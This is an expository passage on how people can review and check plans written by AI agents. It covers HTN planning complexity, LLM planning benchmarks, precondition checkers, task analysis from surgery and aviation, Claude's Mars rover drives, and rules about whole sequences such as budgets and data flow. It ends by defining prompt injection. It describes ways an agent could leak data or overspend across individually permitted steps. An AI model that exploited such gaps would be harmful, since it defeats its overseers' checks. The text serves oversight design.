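Checking whether a given list of primitive actions can run and reaches the goal is quick, since it takes a single pass through the actions' preconditions and effects. Questions about the methods used to break down the goal can be much harder to answer.

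One of these is plan existence, the question of whether the methods allow any executable plan for a given task. In *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (1994), Erol, Hendler and Nau showed that this is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in finite time for every possible set of methods. Their proof uses the likeness to grammars. No program can tell, for every pair of grammars of the common "context-free" type, whether the two share a sentence. Erol, Hendler and Nau turned this into a planning problem with two compound tasks, each of which generates a sentence from one of the grammars. The tasks are unordered, so their steps can be interleaved, and preconditions make them alternate and produce the same word each time. The plan can run only if the grammars share a sentence, so a program that could always decide plan existence could also decide whether any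 two such grammars share a sentence.

For the shop, this means a planner that has searched for an hour without success may be about to find a plan or may never find one. This uncertainty doesn't affect a reviewer who already has a plan to look at. But if an agent reports that the rules leave no way to do a task, software can't always confirm that the report is correct.

The problem becomes decidable if every method puts its tasks in a fixed sequence and the problem is "ground", meaning that particular customers and amounts have replaced all the variables. Höller and colleagues give its complexity as EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time any algorithm needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Practical problems can be much easier. With Ana and Ben, the shop's methods allow ten sequences, which a program could list in an instant.

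A reviewer is more likely to need plan verification, which checks whether the methods could have produced a given list of actions. If the agent submits only the list, verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Brand, Ganian and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* that verification is this hard even in a setting that looks trivial. Their problems have only two different actions and no compound tasks, preconditions or effects. The tasks form several independent chains, each with a fixed order. The hard part is deciding whether the chains can be interleaved to give the submitted list.

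Suppose a plan for thirty customers reads "refund, notify, ask, refund" and so on, without naming anyone. Each customer has a required series of steps, so the checker has to work out which step belongs to which customer. This is hard because the number of possible assignments grows very quickly, and an early wrong guess may not show up until near the end of the list.

The proof depends on actions that look alike. Naming a customer and a charge on every line, as in the plan for Ana and Ben, removes most of the guesswork. Brand and colleagues also note that verification is easy when the network is a single chain of primitive actions, because the checker only has to compare two lists. The hardness result is another reason to include the customer and the charge in each action's definition, and to leave tasks unordered only where that freedom is useful.

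### Submitting the breakdown with the list

An NP-complete problem may be hard to solve, but anyone who has a solution can quickly show that it is correct. A planner that builds its plan from methods has the solution, because it chose a method for every compound task. Höller and colleagues proposed a competition for HTN planners that required each entrant to submit the breakdown as well as the list of actions, because checking the results might otherwise have taken the organisers a long time.

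The breakdown is a tree with the starting task at the top and the primitive actions at the bottom. Ben's part of it looks like this:

- settle complaints
  - repay (Ben, charge 131, £80), using the method for refunds over £50
    - step 5: ask a person
    - step 6: issue refund
    - step 7: notify customer

Software can check the whole tree without guessing:

1. Confirm that the task at the top is the one the shop set.
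2. For each compound task, look up the method that the agent named. Confirm that its condition holds and that the tasks underneath are the ones it lists.
3. Confirm that the order of the list respects every ordering constraint.
4. Confirm that the actions at the bottom of the tree and the actions in the list are the same.
5. Run the list through the preconditions and effects.

For Ana and Ben, this means four compound tasks and eight actions. A longer plan takes longer to check, but the time doesn't grow explosively, as it can with a bare list.

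A flat list is therefore poorly suited to review. If the agent leaves out step 5, the reviewer sees seven plausible lines and will notice the omission only by remembering the £50 rule. With a tree, the agent has to name the method it used to repay Ben. If it names the method for large refunds, the reviewer can see that the question to staff is missing. If it names the method for small refunds, the check fails because £80 is more than £50.

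The tree is also easier for people to read. A staff member can start with the four top-level tasks and open only the ones they have doubts about. *A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* lists communicating with users at several levels of detail as one reason to use a hierarchy.

The checker compares the tree with the shop's methods, so a plan whose tree passes every check follows those methods, even if the language model wrote the list first and made up the tree afterwards. This makes an invented tree much less of a problem than an invented justification for an answer. The check doesn't show that the methods are any good, and somebody has to write and maintain them. Specialists in other fields do similar work when they analyse human jobs.

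### How often language models write valid plans

Traditional HTN planners search through the methods and return only valid plans. A language model generates a plan as text, with no guarantee that each action's preconditions hold. Researchers therefore test such plans against a formal model, usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

PDDL dates from the first International Planning Competition in 1998, whose organisers needed one language for all the entrants. In a PDDL model, the domain defines the available actions with their parameters, preconditions and effects, and the problem lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. PDDL originally had features for hierarchies, but no hierarchical planner entered the competition. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) describes it as the de facto standard for problems without a hierarchy. Checking a plan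 against a PDDL model therefore shows whether the plan can run and reaches the goal, but the model normally has no decomposition methods to compare the plan with.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) uses 50 tasks written in ordinary English, each with a hidden PDDL model. The tasks include stacking blocks, delivering parcels, assigning traffic to servers and moving hospital patients between beds. Ten have no solution. In the offline test, the LLM received the full description and had to return a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the online test, it worked through tools that either inspected the situation or changed it, and any action with an unmet precondition ended the attempt. The experiments covered four LLMs and several ways of prompting them, with 1,800 attempts in all.

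The best offline set-up solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%), and the best online set-up solved 16 (40%). Offline, 89% of the failed plans contained an action that couldn't run at that point in the plan, and few plans ran to the end but missed the goal. A validator can catch this kind of fault before a reviewer reads the plan.

The drop from 78% to 40% is surprising because an online agent could have fetched the whole description, written a plan and then carried it out. The agents seldom worked this carefully, and they inspected the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although the instructions advised them to do so when unsure. Some of the drop is due to a harsh rule, since real software often returns an error and lets the agent try again. Even so, the result supports having an agent write and check a full plan before it acts.

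The agents did worst on the impossible tasks, which they recognised as impossible in 32 of 360 attempts, or about 9%. In the rest, they nearly always tried to produce a plan or started acting. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a task is possible because the agent has a plan for it. If Ana's card is closed and the shop has no other way to pay her, an agent like these would probably still propose a refund.

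These percentages are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, deliberately left out models trained to reason at length before answering, and ran each set-up once per task. They found no statistically significant difference from more elaborate prompting, even when it used 22 times as much text, but the choice of model mattered a good deal. Newer models probably do much better, but these kinds of failure are still worth testing for.

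### Plans in prose and plans in PDDL

An agent can also use PDDL to write its plan. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compared PDDL plans with plans in ordinary prose on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop. For every task, a language model matched the agent's steps to those in a plan based on the work of human experts. The figures are for GPT-5 nano, a small model.

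| | Human plan | Prose plan | PDDL plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps in the plan | 3.0 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Agent's steps that match a human step | n/a | 70.6% | 84.6% |
| Human steps missing from the plan | n/a | 4.2% | 2.2% |

The PDDL plans were shorter and contained about half as many steps with no counterpart in the human plan, so a reviewer has less to read and fewer confusing lines. A formal step can still be wrong. One task asked for Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015, but the agent's PDDL step filtered for cars made "before 2015". The prose version also left out 1992. PDDL may make such a mistake easier to spot, but a reviewer still has to compare the step with the original request.

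The agent also needed more than a good plan. When Aghzal and colleagues gave it the human plans, it completed only 36.4% of the tasks, because it often failed to turn a sensible step into the right clicks. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. All three are small, cheap models, so stronger ones would presumably score higher. But the gap matters for plan review, because a person who approves "select the top result" has approved very little of what the agent has to get right.

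The same experiment offers some evidence for closed sets of actions. When the agent had to write out each action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, usually because the target didn't exist. When it picked from a numbered list of the valid actions on the page, the figure fell to 2%. But with the list, an agent that didn't know what to do tended to pick an arbitrary item. Aghzal and colleagues recommend giving agents an explicit way to signal uncertainty, such as an action that asks for clarification, which the shop's "ask a person" does.

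Letting the agent revise its plan once, after exploring the website, raised the success rate. But the revised plans were further from the human ones, and the share of human steps missing from the PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. The agent may have had good reasons to omit those steps after seeing the website, but someone who approved the original plan couldn't assume that the new one was a small correction.

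### Checking preconditions while the agent works

If most invalid plans fail on a precondition, checking preconditions automatically is an obvious remedy. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated household robot. A language model divides a job into two to five subgoals and writes a series of actions for each, such as "find", "pick" and "open". A program of about 250 lines then checks the actions in order, tracking where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding, and which things are open or switched on. To pick something up, for example, the robot must have found an object and have an empty hand.

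When an action fails the check, the program returns a specific reason and the model rewrites the faulty part. Checking a plan takes about 0.008 milliseconds and doesn't use a language model.

Across four small open models and 38 household tasks, the check blocked 206 actions before they reached the simulator. It helped most with a planner that wrote its whole plan at once, raising the share of steps the simulator accepted by 10.7 percentage points. For planners that already used some structure, the gains were smaller and might have been due to chance.

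Bui and colleagues also tried the system on a separate benchmark with its own scoring. The check removed redundant steps and made more of the smaller models' plans executable, but it didn't increase how often the plans achieved their goals. One would expect this, since the check tests whether a plan can run. It would stop the shop's agent from refunding a charge before the matching step had confirmed it as a duplicate, but it wouldn't detect that the agent's plan had left Ben out.

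How the system repairs plans may matter more for human review. It keeps the boundaries between subgoals, so when one fails during execution, the model rewrites only that subgoal's remaining steps. In tests with one deliberate failure per task, this took an average of 1.18 language model calls, compared with 2.87 to 3.71 for methods that rewrote the whole remaining plan. Every method recovered every time. If Ana's refund failed because of a closed card, this kind of repair would leave Ben's steps unchanged, and staff would need to reread only Ana's.

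Someone has to write the preconditions, but this may become less work. Another program recovered 14 of the 16 rules for the main simulator from records of which actions had succeeded and failed. This method needs many failures to learn from, which is fine in a simulation but less acceptable when the actions issue real refunds.

### Limiting what each step can see

A tree of tasks records what each step is for, but not what information the agent used to carry it out. With an ordinary agent, each new action can draw on everything the model has read so far. *NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a planning language in which each step declares its inputs and the system passes it only those. If an early step summarises a contract and a later one receives only the summary, the later step can't draw on the full text.

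In the refund task, the step that writes to Ana could receive her name, the charge and the amount. It would have no access to Ben's address, so it couldn't disclose the address by mistake. An auditor who found an error in the email could also look up what the step had received.

NormCode numbers every step by its place in the hierarchy, such as 1.3.2, so a person can pause the plan at that step and inspect the inputs. It also separates steps that call a language model from those that only move data around, such as collecting several results into a list. The data-moving steps always produce the same output from the same input, so a reviewer can concentrate on the steps that call a model. The system also translates the plan into plain English for people who don't read the formal notation.

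There is little evidence for NormCode so far. Guan and colleagues report two demonstrations. In one, the system ran its own compiler, the program that turns instructions into executable plans, as a NormCode plan of about 50 steps. In the other, a plan of about 25 steps added numbers of up to 150 digits without an error. Ordinary Python code produced the sums, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how reliable the steps are when a language model carries them out. Guan and colleagues didn't compare NormCode with other systems or test whether reviewers find more mistakes in NormCode plans.

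The explicit inputs also make plans longer. Guan and colleagues estimate that a 10-line Python workflow takes about 30 lines in NormCode, and they advise against using NormCode for jobs that need only one or two calls to a model. The compiler checks that every step has a unique number and declared inputs, but it can't verify that the plan does what its author wanted.

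## How other fields divide work into steps that can be checked

Before software can check a plan against a list of permitted methods, someone has to work out what those methods are. Other fields have done this for decades, often for jobs where a mistake can injure a patient or end a mission. Their experience suggests how much detail a reviewer needs and how much work it takes to provide.

### Hierarchical task analysis

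John Annett and Keith Duncan developed hierarchical task analysis in the 1960s, at first to train people who ran steel and petrochemical plants. In *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (2003), Annett presents it as a way to find where a job is likely to go wrong and what to do about it. The method resembles the hierarchical task networks that planners use, but the analyst usually starts from work that people already do and decides case by case how finely to divide it.

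Earlier methods began with a list of activities. Annett begins with goals, because people can reach the same goal by different routes, and a list of actions can mislead a reader who doesn't know what they are for. The analyst splits each goal into subgoals and describes the work on each one as an operation with four parts. For Ana's refund, they would be:

- goal: Ana has her £40 back
- input, the circumstances that call for the operation: the matching step has confirmed charge 119 as a duplicate
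- action: send £40 to Ana's card
- feedback, the sign that the goal has been met: the payment company confirms that the money has arrived

The input works much like a precondition in STRIPS. STRIPS has no counterpart to feedback, because its planner assumes that an action has the effects on its add list. A designer who fills in the feedback line must decide how the agent will find out whether the refund worked. If the payment company only acknowledges the request, for example, the agent could report a refund that Ana's bank later rejects.

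The analyst also writes a rule for the order of the operations. Annett calls this rule a plan, a narrower use of the word than in "an agent's plan". The most common kind is a fixed sequence, such as refunding Ana and then emailing her. Another depends on a condition, like the shop's rule that staff must approve refunds over £50. A third requires people to pursue two goals at the same time, so they have to divide their attention or, in a team, keep each other informed. Basic task networks can't express this third kind because, although they can leave two tasks unordered, they can't require them to overlap.

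In the early twentieth century, Frank and Lillian Gilbreth described manual work using a small vocabulary of fewer than twenty elementary motions, such as "search", "grasp" and "release", and used the results to remove wasted movement. A list of these motions shows how a worker's hands moved, but little about what the worker was trying to achieve or why they picked up one part rather than another. By the 1950s, as Annett explains, automation was replacing physical effort with the mental work of monitoring machines, and motion study could no longer describe the jobs that mattered most. Similarly, a record of an AI agent's mouse clicks shows little about what the agent was trying to achieve.

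### When to stop dividing a step

An analyst could go on dividing a job almost indefinitely. Annett and Duncan's rule is to stop when the probability of failure multiplied by its cost is acceptable, which they called the p × c criterion. Suppose the shop will accept an expected loss of 50p each time the agent performs a step, and its staff make these estimates:

| Step | Chance of a mistake | Cost of a mistake | Expected loss |
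| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| notify customer | 2% | £5 | 10p |
| match duplicates (one pair) | 4% | £50 | £2 |

The analyst can leave "notify customer" as it is but should examine "match duplicates" more closely. Dividing that step may show where the mistakes come from, though it won't make the step safer on its own. Suppose the agent compares the customer, the amount and the date, and most of its mistakes involve people who deliberately bought the same item twice. The agent should then compare order numbers as well. If that cuts the mistakes to 0.5%, the expected loss falls to 25p and the analyst can stop dividing the step.

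Annett accepts that analysts often have to estimate both numbers. The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing £50 the same as a one-in-a-million chance of losing £500,000, since both come to 50p. A small shop couldn't survive the larger loss, so it should set a separate limit on the possible loss from any step, whatever the probability.

The right level of detail also depends on who does the work. Annett points out that a training course for complete novices may need much more detail than a study of how experts would cope with a new procedure. By the same reasoning, a shop that switches to a more reliable model could give it larger steps, although the person reviewing the plan may still need the smaller ones to understand it.

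There is a mathematical argument for concentrating on the worst steps, which Annett takes from the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis. If the errors of a system's parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

σ²(total) = σ²(1) + σ²(2) + …

If two parts have typical errors of 3 and 4, the whole has a typical error of √(9 + 16) = 5. Halving the larger error reduces the total to 3.6, while halving the smaller one reduces it only to 4.3.

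The assumption that errors are uncorrelated is doubtful for AI agents, because the same model usually performs every step. If the model takes "charged in October" to mean "complained in October", the search, the matching and the report will all be wrong in the same way. An analyst who assessed the steps separately would underestimate the risk.

### Predicting errors in surgery

Stanton (2006), in *Hierarchical task analysis*, includes error prediction among the many uses ergonomists found for the method over more than thirty years. One technique for this is the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), which the nuclear power industry was the first to use. The analyst sorts the steps from a task analysis into five kinds of behaviour, each with its own list of possible errors. The five lists contain 24 errors in total, and the analyst can work through them instead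 of having to imagine everything that might go wrong.

In *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy*, Lavelle, White and colleagues (2020) applied SHERPA to a procedure in which doctors use a camera in the airway to guide the insertion of a breathing tube through the front of a patient's neck. They read the literature, watched seven doctors treat four patients, and divided the procedure into 395 steps. For each kind of behaviour, the table shows the number of steps, a comparable step from the refund task, and an error that SHERPA's list would prompt the shop to consider.

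| Behaviour | Steps in the procedure | Step in the refund task | Possible error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action | 256 | Issue a refund | Right action, wrong object: the agent refunds a charge that wasn't a duplicate |
| Checking | 75 | Confirm that two charges are for one purchase | Check omitted |
| Communication | 24 | Notify the customer | Wrong information: the email gives the wrong amount |
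| Retrieval | 22 | Find the charges | Information incomplete: the search stops at 30 October |
| Selection | 18 | Choose which doubtful pairs to show to staff | Wrong selection |

The analysts then estimate how likely and how serious each error is, and note whether a later step would reveal it before it caused harm. Lavelle and colleagues put the chance of error above 1 in 100 for 185 of the 395 steps, and judged that an error could be life-threatening in 166. Combining the two ratings, they classed 18% of the steps as high-risk. About three quarters of the checks came before the procedure began, when problems are easier to fix.

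The task analysis also includes a conditional rule. Once the new tube is in place, the team normally confirms its position with the camera and then connects the ventilator. If the patient's blood oxygen is below 90%, they connect the ventilator first. A reviewer who knew only the usual order might mistake the change for an error.

The risk scores are rougher than they look, because analysts rank probability from 1 to 4 and seriousness from 1 to 3 and then multiply the ranks, which isn't the same as multiplying a probability by the amount of harm. *The application of human reliability analysis to carpal tunnel decompression* (Lucey, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) used the same scales for an operation that relieves pressure on a nerve in the wrist. Choosing the wrong size of tourniquet was rated fairly likely but with no noticeable effect on the patient, and it scored 3. Failing to clear the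 air from a syringe also scored 3, though it was rated unlikely but capable of permanent harm.

The cut-offs for risk levels also vary. Lucey and colleagues divided the operation into 46 steps and rated 21 as medium risk, 25 as low and none as high. But four of the medium-risk steps scored 6, which Lavelle and colleagues would have called high. Anyone who uses scores like these to decide which lines of an agent's plan to review should look at serious but unlikely errors separately.

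Lucey and colleagues also proposed a remedy for each error. Many are just reminders to the surgeon, such as to remove the tourniquet. Software offers a better option, because a designer can make an easily forgotten step a precondition of a later one. For example, the shop's "write report" action could require that the agent has emailed everyone who received a refund. A plan without those emails would then fail an automatic check.

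Both studies rely on the judgement of a few experts, and neither measured whether patients did better as a result. Lucey and colleagues think the method is hard to apply to emergencies, where it might add to the team's burden, and to complex operations that vary a lot between patients. They chose carpal tunnel surgery partly because it follows a well-known sequence.

### Agreeing on the steps of an operation

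Surgeons may perform the same operation in different ways, so a list of steps from one hospital may not suit another. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* (Campioni-Norman, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes how a European and an American society of endoscopic surgeons plan to deal with this. The societies want trained raters to test surgeons' skill by scoring operations in person or on video, so they first need an agreed account of what the surgeon should do.

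The framework distinguishes a step from the method for performing it and the result it should achieve. For example, inserting a port, the opening for a surgical instrument, is a step. The method is to push the instrument in at a right angle and keep its tip in view throughout, and the result should be a well-placed port with no injury to the surrounding tissue. In the refund task, the step might be "issue refund", the method is to return the money to the original card, and the result should be that Ana has paid for her purchase exactly once. Agents' plans often give only the step, so the reviewer has to supply the method and the result.

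Two to four experts draft the list of steps from videos of several surgeons, and researchers then interview a larger group, typically more than 15, about good and bad performance of each step. The experts rate every step and technical variation as mandatory, optional or prohibited. They vote in several rounds and see the previous results and comments each time. The framework's recommended threshold is 70% agreement, and a steering committee settles any items still unresolved after the voting.

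These three ratings would also work for the shop's methods. Staff could make asking about Ben's £80 mandatory, apologising in the email optional, and sending a refund to a different card prohibited. A closed vocabulary alone determines only what the agent can do.

The framework's estimates for the stages from the literature review to the pilot add up to roughly 16 to 20 months for one procedure, if the stages run one after another. Raters then need a manual and a set of reference videos that experts have already scored. The combined framework dates from a two-day meeting in 2025 and has little track record of its own so far, but both societies had already used similar methods to build assessment tools.

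### Standard messages in air traffic control

On many routes, particularly over oceans, pilots and air traffic controllers exchange text messages through a system called controller-pilot data link. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) defines a standard set of messages with blanks to fill in, such as "climb to [level]" and "proceed direct to [position]".

The set of replies is fixed too. A pilot can answer an instruction to climb with "wilco", meaning "will comply", or with "unable" or "standby". "Standby" postpones the decision and leaves the exchange open. "Roger" only confirms receipt of a message, so it isn't an acceptable answer to an instruction. A pilot who can follow only one of two instructions in a message replies "unable" to the whole message, which prevents confusion about which part they accepted.

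The approval step for an agent's plan could use the same distinctions. An employee who clicks "OK" may mean that they have read the plan, agree with it, or agree with most of it. Separate buttons for "approve", "reject" and "not yet" would give the shop a clearer record.

When controllers give a clearance by voice, the pilot reads it back and the controller listens for mistakes. ICAO doesn't normally require a spoken read-back for data-link messages, because the crew can see the text. But a pilot can misread an instruction and still reply "wilco", so that reply gives the controller less information than a read-back. In the refund task, a read-back would be most useful when staff answer in their own words. If someone replies "yes, the second one", the agent could return "refund charge 131, £80, to Ben" and wait for confirmation.

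No set of standard messages covers every situation, so data link also has a free-text message, much as many software agents have a free-form action for whatever their other tools can't do. Controllers and pilots are supposed to use free text only when no standard message fits. Software can find the level in a "climb to" message and compare it with the aircraft's actual altitude, but it can't reliably do the same with free text. Free text is also harder to read for people whose first language isn't English.

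### How Claude planned two drives on Mars

In one case from spaceflight, a language model wrote the plan. A radio signal can take about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover, so nobody can steer one from Earth in real time. Drivers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) usually study images of the ground and lay out waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. They send the whole route at once and see the result only afterwards. A rover can get stuck for good, as Spirit did when it drove into a sand trap in 2009.

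On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover followed waypoints chosen by Claude. It drove 210 metres the first time and 246 metres the second, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). JPL's account and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* together describe the process:

1. JPL's engineers gathered data and lessons from years of driving the rover and gave them to Claude through the coding agent Claude Code.
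2. Claude analysed images taken from orbit and data on the slope of the ground, identifying features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples.
3. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints.
4. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that engineers originally developed for the Mars Exploration Rover mission.
5. The engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that covered more than 500,000 variables.
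6. They reviewed the route, made some changes and sent it to Mars.

Claude wrote its plan in the rover's own command language, so the engineers could check it in the simulation they use every day for their own drives. If Claude had described the route in prose, someone would have had to translate it into commands and might have introduced new mistakes.

JPL describes the simulation as a way to make sure that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that it projected the rover's position and predicted hazards along the route. The figure of 500,000 variables is therefore little evidence of how well the simulation represented the sand and rocks that the drivers had to worry about.

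The engineers needed to make only minor changes. Anthropic describes one, made where the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level images, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, so the drivers split the route more precisely there than Claude had.

JPL's statement that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's version. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* supports Anthropic. Its map of the second drive shows that human drivers determined the first stretch of the route, using images the rover had taken of the ground ahead. So people contributed more to the drives than JPL's summary suggests.

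The change at the corridor is the most useful detail for anyone designing a plan review, because the drivers improved the route using information that the planner lacked. If they had looked only at the waypoints and the orbital images, they might well have approved the route unchanged. Similarly, a shop employee who can see a list of disputed charges may notice that the bank has already repaid Ana, which they couldn't learn from the agent's plan alone, however carefully they read it.

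Two successful drives are too few to show how often Claude's routes would fail. The engineers estimate that using Claude would halve the time they spend planning routes, but neither organisation reports a measured comparison with human planners. Claude's route planning also doesn't seem to have become routine by the following autumn. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, August 2026) mentions only the two December drives. When Perseverance later broke the record for distance driven on another planet, CBS News' *Perseverance Mars rover sets new driving record on surface of another world* credited the rover's own navigation system, AutoNav.

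### What the rover decides for itself

AutoNav is older than the experiment with Claude and chooses the rover's path between waypoints. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, a paper on the rover's operations, report how far Perseverance had driven in each mode by 11 December 2025:

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth, whatever its cameras detect | 9.9 km |
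| Guarded | Follows the path but stops at an obstacle | 0.3 km |
| Avoid all | Steers around obstacles and forbidden areas | 31.9 km |

For about three quarters of the distance, then, the drivers approved waypoints and limits rather than the exact path. On the second of Claude's drives, for instance, the self-driving software could pick routes only inside areas that NASA calls "keep-in zones". The drivers can replay a drive afterwards in a visualisation tool, which NASA says helps them understand why the rover chose one path over the others.

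The shop's staff do something similar when they approve a refund rule before the agent has found the charges. As on Mars, this works only if the limits are enforced without relying on the agent to follow them.

The rover's schedule is also flexible. A separate onboard planner, unrelated to Claude, arrived in a software update in late 2023. It makes scheduling decisions on the spot to waste less time and energy, as Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) explain in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*. The planner raised scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity* (2026). A fixed timetable would have been easier to audit, but the mission would have done less science.

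Expert review doesn't prevent every failure. During the climb out of Jezero Crater, planners expected one hill to be simple because it was only moderately steep and resembled ground that rovers had crossed before. But the soil was so loose that the wheels could hardly grip. Many drives ended early when the rover exceeded its slip limits, which protected it from a mistake that nobody had spotted in the plan. The planners then noticed exposed rocks on the northern side of the hill, guessed that it would be less slippery, and eventually got the rover to the top that way.

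Sometimes the reviewers spot a problem and go ahead anyway. Maimone and colleagues describe a small rock that scientists wanted to grind. The operators thought it would probably turn under the drill, but decided that this could only interrupt the work, not damage the rover. The rock did move and the drill stopped, though by then it had exposed enough of the surface to study. The decision fits the p × c criterion, under which a likely failure can be acceptable if it does little harm.

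### The conditions these fields share

Surgery, aviation and rover driving all depend on circumstances that an ordinary user of AI agents may not have, one of which is stable, repetitive work. Surgeons in Ireland perform about 1,700 carpal tunnel operations a year, so spending months describing the steps is worthwhile. Rover drivers face new ground every day, but they use the same vehicle and the same commands. An office agent might plan a trip in the morning and tidy a database in the afternoon, using websites that can change without notice. The shop's refunds are closer to carpal tunnel surgery, which makes them a favourable case for a closed action vocabulary.

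The reviewers in these fields also have extensive training. One stretch of Martian ground was so featureless that the rover's cameras couldn't measure its progress, and two drives stopped early. The planners switched off the standard protection and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. They knew from the design specifications that the rover could still free itself after spinning its wheels in place for that distance, and they had seen that the ground was firm. A reviewer without this knowledge would have had to either leave the rover where it was or take a risk they couldn't assess.

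Such expertise is expensive and easy to lose. Perseverance's robotic operations team has had up to 60 engineers. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 left in little more than a year and that, because of budget cuts, the mission could replace only 40% of them. The shop's employee may know a great deal about refunds, but has probably never studied the kinds of mistakes that language models make.

A third condition is a safe place to try the plan. JPL has its simulation and a full-scale copy of the rover on Earth. When engineers removed motors from the copy for other tests, they couldn't finish testing new driving software, so they sent the software to Mars with the untested features turned off. Lavelle and colleagues tried their list of steps on a manikin. Some agents have an equivalent. Coding agents, for example, can work on a copy of a program and run its tests. The shop could test its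 refunds on a copy of its accounts, but that couldn't show what Ana had meant to buy.

The last condition is time. A stationary rover can usually wait another day for instructions. A pilot has much less time, but has only one short message to judge and can answer "standby". People often use agents to get work done quickly, and a careful review can use up much of the time saved. The delay hardly matters for the shop's October refunds, which can wait overnight, but an agent that blocks stolen cards has to act before the thief spends the money.

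## Why approving every step is not approving the plan

A plan can be unacceptable as a whole even if a reviewer understands every action in it, sees which method each one came from and finds each one acceptable. The case for plan review relies on the assumption that acceptable actions make an acceptable plan, which is true for some things a reviewer cares about but not for others, such as the agent's total spending or who ends up with a customer's details.

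### Rules about steps and rules about sequences

"No refund exceeds £100" is a rule about individual steps. Someone can check each refund without looking at the others, and if every refund passes, so does the plan. But to check that "the refunds total no more than £2,000", they have to add the refunds together, so this rule is about the whole sequence.

A rule that applies to one action at a time allows every plan made up of allowed actions, in any order and with any number of repeats. So if repeating or reordering acceptable actions can produce a plan that nobody would accept, such a rule isn't enough.

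Preconditions can do more because they depend on the state as well as the action. For example, the precondition on "issue refund" blocks a second refund of Ana's charge 119. In general, a check on single actions can enforce a rule about a sequence if the state includes the facts about earlier steps that the rule depends on. The designer has to work out which facts those are.

### A shared budget

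Sterling gives an example with two agents and a budget of $100,000. Agent A can spend $45,000 or nothing, and agent B can spend $60,000 or nothing. Each amount is within the budget, but together they come to $105,000. Each agent sees only its own part of the state, so neither can tell that the total is over budget. Database researchers call this kind of failure write skew.

The rule that prevents it is an invariant on the total state:

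spent by A + spent by B ≤ $100,000

The system has to test the invariant on the state that each proposal would lead to, one proposal at a time. If A's proposal comes first, the total rises to $45,000, and the system then refuses B's because it would bring the total to $105,000. If the system compared both proposals with the opening total of zero, both would pass. Sterling's Agentic Redux avoids this by letting only one component change the state. Sterling criticises the common alternative of asking a language model whether a change is acceptable, since the system then follows the answer even when it is wrong.

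The invariant keeps the agents within budget, but the system would refuse B's purchase for arriving second even if it were far more useful than A's. A person who sees both proposals in one plan can choose between them.

### A permitted read and a permitted message

Permission rules for single actions also do little to control where information goes. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that an agent might read a secret in one step and leak it in a later one, with permission for both steps. The shop's agent is allowed to read Ana's customer record and to email Ben, but it shouldn't email Ana's address to Ben.

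In an example rule from Nian and colleagues, an agent that has read a protected class of data may not contact an outside network unless something has first removed the sensitive parts. An auditor can check compliance mechanically if the log shows what class of data each step read, which steps contacted an outside network, and whether any step in between removed the sensitive parts.

This rule is easy to check but too broad for the shop. Once the agent had read Ana's record, it couldn't email anyone, even Ana. A data-flow rule is more precise because it concerns the information itself:

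a message may depend only on data that its recipient is allowed to read

An email containing Ana's charge number could then go to Ana but not to Ben. To enforce this, the system has to know where every part of a message came from. That is very hard with an ordinary agent, because each action can draw on everything the model has read.

### Many small refunds

Suppose the matching step wrongly treats any two payments of the same amount in the same week as duplicates, and returns 400 pairs instead of 31. At £40 each, the refunds come to £16,000, a total nobody at the shop would have approved. Yet each refund is below the £50 at which staff have to approve it, and each meets its precondition because the matching step has "confirmed" the charge.

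A cumulative limit would stop this:

refunds in the last 24 hours + this refund ≤ £2,000, or else ask a person

The 31 genuine refunds come to £1,240, so a normal October stays within the limit. With 400 pairs, the agent would stop after 50 refunds. Adding up the whole list after the matching step, before any refund goes out, would be better still because the shop would lose nothing. The limit should cover a period rather than a single run, because otherwise the count restarts with every run. The £50 rule has a similar gap, so the shop should apply it to each customer's total refunds.

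### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

People can check a plan as a whole only if it is complete before it runs and then stays the same. An ordinary agent chooses each action after reading the result of the last one, so text in a customer's message or on a web page can change what it does next. Deliberately putting instructions in such text is called prompt injection.

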